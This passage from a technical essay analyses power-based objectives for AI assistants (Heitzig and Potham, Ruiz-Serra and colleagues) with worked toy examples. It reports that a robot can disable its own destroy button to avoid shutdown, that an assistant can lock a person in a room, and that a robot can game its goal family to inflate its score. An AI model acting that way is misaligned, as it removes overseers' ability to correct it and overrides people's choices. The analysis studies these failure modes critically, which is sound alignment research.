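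| Additional reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| future tasks, baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| future tasks, no baseline, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
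| future tasks, baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for being able to return to the start fails in Box and Soko-coin because the task itself requires irreversible moves. Once the agent has lost that reward, more damage brings no further penalty. The future-task reward still distinguishes a box in a corner from one that the agent can move again.

The Sushi test is closest to the exit example because a person is about to finish something that cannot be undone. The exact agent took the dish away in every episode without a baseline, but never did so with one. The customer needed no help, however, so the test shows that the baseline stops an agent from interfering, but not whether an assistant built this way would do anything useful.

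Turner's thesis offers a justification for the future-task reward that also marks its limit. He describes a game in which an assistant doesn't know the true reward function at first, and a human reveals it with a fixed probability q at every step. Until then, the best plan maximises, in each state,

(1 − q) · (average reward) + q · (average of the best attainable total)

with later steps discounted by (1 − q)γ. The averages run over the reward functions that the human might reveal. The method of Krakovna and colleagues is approximately the special case in which each possible reward function pays for reaching one state. Keeping options open is valuable in this game because the goal is still unknown. Once the human reveals it, the assistant's best plan is to pursue that goal and to stop weighing the alternatives. In the exit example, the person reveals their goal by walking to the door.

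## Scoring attainable goals instead of open options

The future-task reward gives a finished task a little value, because being at home is itself one of the goals it counts. Heitzig and Potham build a complete objective on a similar idea. They object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, since it counts every distinguishable future whether or not anybody would want it. Their assistant estimates how well the person would attain each goal they might have, without guessing which one they have, and tries to keep those prospects good over time.

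### From one goal to a long-term score

A goal is a set of states in which the person has what they want. The capability C(s, g) measures how well a person in state s would attain goal g if they pursued it. With the person's discount δ, the recursion is:

C(s, g) = 1 if s already satisfies g

C(s, g) = 0 if s is a terminal state that does not satisfy g

C(s, g) = δ · (expected value of C at the next state) otherwise

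A goal that the person is sure to reach in three steps has a capability of δ³. The expected value uses the assistant's policy and a model of how this person behaves when they want g, including their mistakes. Heitzig and Potham derive the general shape of the recursion from six conditions, one of which is that capability depends only on the probabilities of what happens. More than one form meets these conditions, and Heitzig and Potham use the simplest.

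Individual power combines the capabilities:

I(s) = log₂ X(s), where X(s) = sum over all goals g of C(s, g)^ζ

X is an effective number of attainable goals. The exponent ζ has to be above 1, so that goals the person can attain more reliably count for more. With ζ = 2, a person who can attain either of two goals with certainty has X = 2, or 1 bit. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, and so can attain any one of four goals with 50% probability, has X = 4 · 0.25 = 1, or 0 bits.

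Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 for symmetry. Suppose one of k outcomes will occur. A person who can pick the outcome has log₂ k bits. If chance picks it with equal probabilities and the person has no influence, the formula gives (1 − ζ) · log₂ k, which is −log₂ k when ζ = 2.

Adding options does not always increase a person's power, because capability depends on the person's mistakes. If a person chooses among k actions and errs more often as k grows, individual power peaks at about k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), whereas empowerment keeps rising with every added option. Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. For β = 2 and ζ = 2, individual power peaks at about six options.

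Every state must satisfy at least one goal, a requirement that Heitzig and Potham call coverage. It guarantees that X is at least 1 and individual power is at least zero. Without coverage, a person who has finished the task and gone home, and can attain none of the listed goals, would have X = 0 and an individual power of minus infinity. With coverage, that person's individual power is 0 bits if home satisfies exactly one goal, the same value as under ordinary empowerment.

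The last steps combine people, time and uncertainty, with an exponent for each. For one person, with these three exponents at 1, the assistant maximises

−[1/X(s₀) + γ/X(s₁) + γ²/X(s₂) + …]

averaged over what may happen, where γ is the assistant's discount. (Heitzig and Potham report the result in bits, as minus the base-2 logarithm of the bracket, which ranks actions the same way.) Each step costs 1 divided by the effective number of goals. A step at 0 bits costs 1, a step at 2 bits costs 0.25 and a step at 10 bits costs about 0.001, so moments with little power dominate the total. Heitzig and Potham want this, because their main worry is that people lose power.

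The rule for combining people has the same emphasis. With an exponent of 1, if one person drops from 1 bit to 0, no gain to another person who has 1 bit can offset the loss. This protects a person's last choice, but it also applies when one of two such people goes home for good.

### Asking for confirmation and then obeying

Heitzig and Potham argue that their assistant, though it protects a person's options, would sometimes ask the person to confirm an order that uses them up, and would then obey. A short delay has some value because the order might be a mistake, and an irreversible action removes the chance to change it. But an assistant that never obeyed would make the goal behind the order unattainable, which also lowers the person's power.

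In Proposition 8, they work this out for a person who wants the assistant to do either A or B. The assistant first commits to a number k. The person then gives an order and confirms it k − 1 times, one step each, with probability ε of a mistake in each input. If all k inputs agree, the assistant carries out the order and the game ends. Otherwise the round starts again.

A round ends correctly with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ and wrongly with probability εᵏ, when the person makes the same mistake every time. Write q for the remaining probability, that the round has to be repeated. The capability for either goal is then

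C = δᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − δᵏq)

and individual power is 1 + 2 · log₂ C for ζ = 2. The paper's example has ε = 10% and δ = 0.99. These figures follow from the formula:

| Requests for confirmation | Correct in the end | Average number of steps | Capability | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 | 0.891 | 0.67 bits |
| 1 | 98.8% | 2.4 | 0.964 | 0.89 bits |
| 2 | 99.9% | 4.1 | 0.958 | 0.88 bits |
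| 3 | 99.98% | 6.1 | 0.941 | 0.82 bits |

One request is best for this person. It removes most of the errors and adds less than one and a half steps on average. A second request removes about one more error in a hundred, which isn't worth the extra time to this person. Someone with a discount factor below about 0.936 would be better off with no requests.

At δ = 0.99, the number of requests for confirmation rises and then falls as the person's error rate grows. The assistant obeys at once if the person errs 1% of the time, asks twice at 30%, and goes back to asking once at 48%, because by then the person often fails to confirm a correct order.

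The difference between one request and two is small enough that the discounting convention can reverse it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) gets two requests from the same error rate and discount because it discounts only the rounds that have to be repeated, and not the time the final round takes.

Proposition 8 assumes an assistant's discount of zero. The assistant scores only the state right after it has chosen k, and nothing that happens once it obeys affects the choice. The 2025 paper expects more requests if the assistant also cares about later steps, because delay preserves the person's power. Whether that is right depends on how the game ends. These are new calculations with an assistant's discount of 0.9, in which A and B are the only goals:

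| Requests for confirmation | Score if the game stops after the order | Score if the final state repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.53 | −9.63 |
| 1 | −2.02 | −9.02 |
| 2 | −2.55 | −8.51 |

If the final state repeats, the person has 0 bits of empowerment at every later step, and the assistant can postpone this by delaying. If the game instead ends at the final state, delaying only adds penalized steps, so the assistant obeys immediately, even though one order in ten is a mistake.

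The assistant still prefers obeying to refusing when the final state repeats. A person whose orders never have any effect can attain neither A nor B, so X is 0 and every step carries an infinite penalty. Refusing therefore scores minus infinity, compared with −9.63 for obeying at once, which is why the assistant obeys in the end. The argument covers few cases, because refusing is this bad here only when A and B are all that the person could want. A person in a locked room could still attain some goals inside it.

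The commitment to k also matters. Suppose the person has just given the last confirmation, the final state repeats, and the assistant is free to ask once more. Obeying now scores −10 from the next step on, while asking again before obeying scores higher, at about −9.58. The assistant faces the same comparison after the next confirmation, and if it always asked again, the person would have no capability. Without a binding commitment, the result therefore depends on how the assistant predicts its own later behaviour.

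### The exit example under this objective

Let each of the five places be a goal, with δ = 0.99, ζ = 2, the other exponents at 1 and an assistant's discount of 0.9. The person can stay where they are, which already satisfies one goal, and can reach each of the other available places in one step. A new calculation gives:

| Where the person is | Capabilities for the five goals | Effective number of goals | Individual power | Cost of one step |
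|---|---|---|---|---|
| room, door locked | 1, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0 | 3.94 | 1.98 bits | 0.254 |
| room, door open | 1, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 4.92 | 2.30 bits | 0.203 |
| at the goal | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 1 |

If the assistant locks the door, the person receives a penalty of 0.254 at every step, and the score is −2.54. If it opens the door and the person leaves at once, the penalty is 0.203 at the start and 1 at the next step. The score is −1.10 if the game stops there. If the goal state repeats, the penalty of 1 recurs at every later step and the score is −9.20.

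So the assistant opens the door under one ending rule and locks it under the other. With ordinary empowerment, the two rules gave the same total because a finished task added zeros. Here every step has a negative score, as if a constant were subtracted from each step, so stopping keeps all later negative scores out of the person's total.

As one condition behind the objective, Heitzig and Potham require that adding a final state of unlimited power not change the score. So ending the game is worth the same as giving the person unlimited power from then on. This makes the open door attractive for a poor reason, since opening it also scores −1.10 if the fifth place is the pit and the game stops there.

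The stopping rule can make an early end score better than an ordinary life. Ending in a terminal state at the next step gives a penalty of 1. Carrying on with X effective goals at every step gives a penalty of 10/X when the assistant's discount factor is 0.9, so carrying on scores better only if X is more than 10. At a discount factor of 0.99, X must be more than 100.

Under this rule, the assistant's choice can also reverse twice as it becomes more patient. For a person who leaves at once, it opens the door when its discount is below 0.07, locks it between 0.07 and 0.73, and opens it again above 0.73. A moderately patient assistant locks the door mostly because of the penalty for arriving, while a very patient one opens it mostly because the small penalties of the locked room never end.

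When the goal state repeats, the objective is stricter than ordinary empowerment. The assistant lets a determined person out only if its discount is below 0.063, compared with 0.139 for summed empowerment. At a discount of 0.9, the assistant opens the door only for someone whose chance of leaving is below 0.0075 per step, and who therefore stays more than 130 steps on average.

Heitzig and Potham expect an assistant that cares about later power to hand over the means of self-harm only if the person will most probably not use them. By the same logic, the assistant would unlock the door only if the person will most probably not leave, because the objective gives leaving the same low score as self-harm.

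A plain discounted sum of individual power, which they list in their derivation as another possible form, doesn't help. It gives 19.8 bits for locking and 2.3 for opening, whichever ending rule applies.

Two further features of the proposal could soften these results. The first is that the assistant chooses each action with a probability proportional to its cost raised to the power −β_r. This makes the choice less certain but doesn't change which action is more likely under each rule. With β_r = 1, the assistant opens the door 70% of the time under the stopping rule and 22% under the repeating rule. With β_r = 5, the value in the 2025 experiment, those chances become 98% and 0.2%.

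The second is to use the score as a limit on what an assistant may do while it pursues another aim, such as helping with a known request. An action would be allowed if the long-term score after it is at least as good as the score for the person's present power continuing forever. If the door is locked at first, the limit is −2.54, and opening it is allowed if the game stops at the goal but forbidden if the goal repeats. If the door is open at first, the limit is −2.03, and under the repeating rule neither action meets it, because locking the door scores −2.54 and leaving it alone scores −9.20. Heitzig and Potham warn that constraints of this kind can be impossible to satisfy, and this can happen simply because a person is about to go home.

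### Which ending rule the paper uses

Heitzig and Potham define the objective for finite games that never return to an earlier state and that end in a terminal state. They use the stopping rule, which counts the terminal state's cost once and nothing after it. The exit example is not such a game, because the person can return to a place, but one of the paper's examples has the same form as the exit example and uses the other rule.

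In that example, a robot has a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. The person has more power with the robot's help than without it. Destroying the robot leads to a state that repeats forever, in which the person has the lower level of power. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the robot would usually allow the pause button but disable the destroy button, because destruction would make the person's loss permanent.

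The conclusion depends on the repetition. In a new calculation, let the person have 3 bits with the robot's help and 1 bit without it, plus 1 bit for each button that works. The assistant's discount is 0.9, and the person never presses pause but presses destroy with probability 0.5 at each step if it works. These are the scores:

| Buttons that work | Destroyed state repeats | Game stops at destruction |
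|---|---|---|
| none | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| pause | −0.63 | −0.63 |
| pause and destroy | −4.15 | −0.47 |

The robot disables the destroy button if its destruction is modeled as a repeating state, but leaves both buttons working if that state is terminal. A repeating state is clearly the better model of the robot's destruction, because the person's life goes on. The person's life also goes on after a finished task, but if the designer applies the repeating rule there too, the assistant has a reason to lock the door.

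The 2025 experiment doesn't settle the matter. A person stood in a small grid behind a locked door that only the robot could open, and every open cell counted as a possible goal. Both discounts were 0.99. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way without being told which cell the person wanted. This shows that the objective can produce several steps of useful help. But opening the door gave the person access to many more cells, which raised individual power and would raise empowerment for the same reason. The experiment also varied neither the ending rule nor the assistant's discount.

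### Power, revealed goals and empowerment

Individual power differs from empowerment mainly in the starting state, where it asks for goals instead of distinguishable outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove how the two are related. They place a third quantity between them, goal revelation, which is the number of bits that a person's trajectory gives an observer about which of N equally likely goals they were pursuing. The chain is:

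floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from the person's real behaviour ≤ empowerment

The last two links say that a goal can show up in the world only through the person's actions, and that real behaviour is one of the behaviours over which empowerment takes its maximum. The first link uses an observer who guesses the goal by checking which one the trajectory satisfied. This works if no trajectory can satisfy two goals. The guess is right with a probability of at least 2ᴵ/N, where I is individual power. A standard result called Fano's inequality turns a limit on the error rate into a limit on the remaining uncertainty. With c = 2ᴵ/N, and I between 0 and log₂ N, the floor is

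B = c · I + (1 − c) · log₂[(N − 2ᴵ)/(N − 1)]

It rises with individual power and reaches log₂ N when the person can surely attain every goal.

High values lower in the chain therefore guarantee high values above, but the reverse fails at each stage. In the useless-switches example, empowerment was large but no goals were attainable. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' second counterexample concerns revelation. An interface offers two goals. It delivers the intended one 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that looks the same for both. The connections are then swapped, so that a person who tries for either goal gets the other. An observer who knows the wiring learns 0.9 bits in either case, but the person's capability falls from 0.9 to 0 for both goals, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0. Because the swap leaves revelation unchanged, no function of revelation alone can guarantee that people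 get what they want.

The counterexample assumes that the person's behaviour stays fixed. Someone who noticed the swap could press the other button and recover all of their capability. The problem therefore arises with interfaces that people have not yet learned, or that change faster than people can learn them.

Locking the exit gives a simpler case of the same separation. In a new calculation, the candidate goals are the four places where the person is not standing, since the chain requires that no goal is attained at the start. The person goes straight to the one they want, or stands still if it is behind the locked door. Over one step without discounting:

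| Quantity | Door open | Door locked |
|---|---|---|
| empowerment | 2.32 bits | 2 bits |
| goal revelation | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| individual power | 2 bits | 1.58 bits |
| floor from individual power | 2 bits | 0.79 bits |

Locking the door leaves revelation at its maximum. The person who stands still has shown clearly that they wanted to leave.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 50,000 random one-step situations, grouped into 1,000 environments of 50, with no trap deliberately built in. Every outcome counted as a goal. The ordering held in every situation. Individual power averaged 1.23 bits. The minimum revelation it guarantees averaged 0.27 bits, a little over half of the actual average of 0.50 bits.

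Empowerment and revelation picked the same best situation in 57.8% of the environments, and revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Random picks would agree in 2%, so the measures track each other. The situation with the highest floor ranked on average at the 96th percentile for revelation. But agreement fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew, and the environments were favourable, with no useless options or swapped goals. They also lasted a single step, so the results don't cover what happens after a goal is reached.

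A second lower bound from the same paper is more useful for checking an assistant already in use. It uses two averages from records of past interactions: the share of people who attained the goal they pursued and the average number of goals that a trajectory satisfied. For the four goals above, both averages are 1 with the door open, which gives a bound of 2 bits. With the door locked, both are 0.75 and the bound drops to 1.07 bits. Finishing counts as a success, so the bound does not fall when people finish and go home.

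However, someone has to find out which goal each person was pursuing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also advise against training on the measure, because rewarding a system for its own measurement corrupts the measurement.

### A model of the person

Ordinary empowerment needs a model of the environment. Individual power also needs a model of how a person behaves when pursuing each goal. The guarantees in the chain apply to the modelled person, and they carry over to the real one only as far as the model is right. Heitzig and Potham worry that training could produce "convenient" models and what they call wishful thinking. In the exit example with a repeating goal, the open door looks safe if the model predicts that people hardly ever leave, and disastrous if it predicts that they leave readily. The assistant would then treat the same person differently depending on a forecast that the person cannot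 see.

They reply that such a model requires less than it seems to. It describes how people in general behave given a goal, which can be learned from statistical data, and does not require knowing what this person wants. Soft maximisation also limits how strongly the assistant exploits an error in the model. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest refining the model during use and bounding its error, which would let the guarantees apply to real people, but nobody has yet done this for the objective.

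### Who chooses the candidate goals

The sum over goals gives every goal the same weight, so the assistant's choice can depend on how many goals the designer lists for each place. If the designer describes being at home as being warm, being with family and being in bed, home satisfies three goals. In a new calculation with a repeating goal state, the assistant still locks the door when home satisfies three goals, but opens it when home satisfies four. If the designer describes each of the four places in the room in as many ways as home, the assistant locks the door again.

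Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others, and that this can lead to mistakes and manipulation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot maximising the score can game the choice of its own goal family, but they leave the analysis and a proposed fix to a companion manuscript. An assistant that could edit the goal family could raise the score more easily by adding goals the person already satisfies than by helping with difficult ones.

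One way to take the choice out of anyone's hands is to derive the list from the model of the world. Heitzig and Potham suggest making every possible continuation of the person's path a goal, which gives the recursion

X(s) = 1 + δ^ζ · sum over next states s′ of (probability of reaching s′ when aiming for it)^ζ · X(s′)

An absorbing goal then scores more than zero, because staying for one step, staying for two steps and so on count as different goals. With continuations of up to three steps, a new calculation gives 1.96 bits at the goal. But the locked room rises to 6.33 bits, because the number of possible paths there multiplies at every step. At an assistant's discount of 0.9, locking the door scores −0.12, while opening it scores −0.24 if the game stops at the goal and −2.33 if the goal repeats, so the assistant now locks the door under both rules. Without a limit on the length of the continuations,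 the room's value has no upper bound.

The automatic list removes one person's influence over the goals, but it brings back the preference for having many paths, which made the useless switches attractive.

### Weighting goals by what the assistant learns

Heitzig and Potham's other suggestion is to replace the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by the assistant's beliefs about what the person wants. The assistant would start out ignorant and update those beliefs as it learned. Fast learning would make it resemble an ordinary assistant that works out the person's goal and pursues it, while slow learning or quick forgetting would keep it close to one that only preserves power.

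In this version of the exit example, home has weight w and the four places share the rest equally. The person still leaves at once. In a new calculation, the assistant opens the door when w exceeds about 9% if the game stops at the goal, and about 48% if the goal state repeats. The ending rule still matters, but the assistant opens the door under either rule once it is fairly confident of the person's goal.

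Weights also distinguish the pit from the way home. If the fifth place is a pit with a weight of 1%, opening the door scores −91 even when the game stops there, compared with −10.3 for locking it. The weighted objective gives a very low score to an end state that hardly anyone wants, while the unweighted objective scored it like any other.

When the assistant scores attainable goals, a person trying the door handle gives it more reason to unlock the door. Suppose the assistant starts with a 20% probability on each of the five places and can still unlock the door after watching the person's first move. It assumes people choose the right action for their goal 90% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other four at random. If the person tries the handle, the probability that they want to go home rises from 20% to 90%. Under summed empowerment, the same move gave the assistant more reason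 to keep the door locked.

The drawback is that the assistant has to infer goals, which Heitzig and Potham set out to avoid because people's goals change and behaviour often fits several of them. The inference also depends on an accurate model of the person. If someone tries the handle of the pit's door because they believe it leads home, an assistant that assumes people know the layout will put 90% of the weight on the pit as their goal and open the door.
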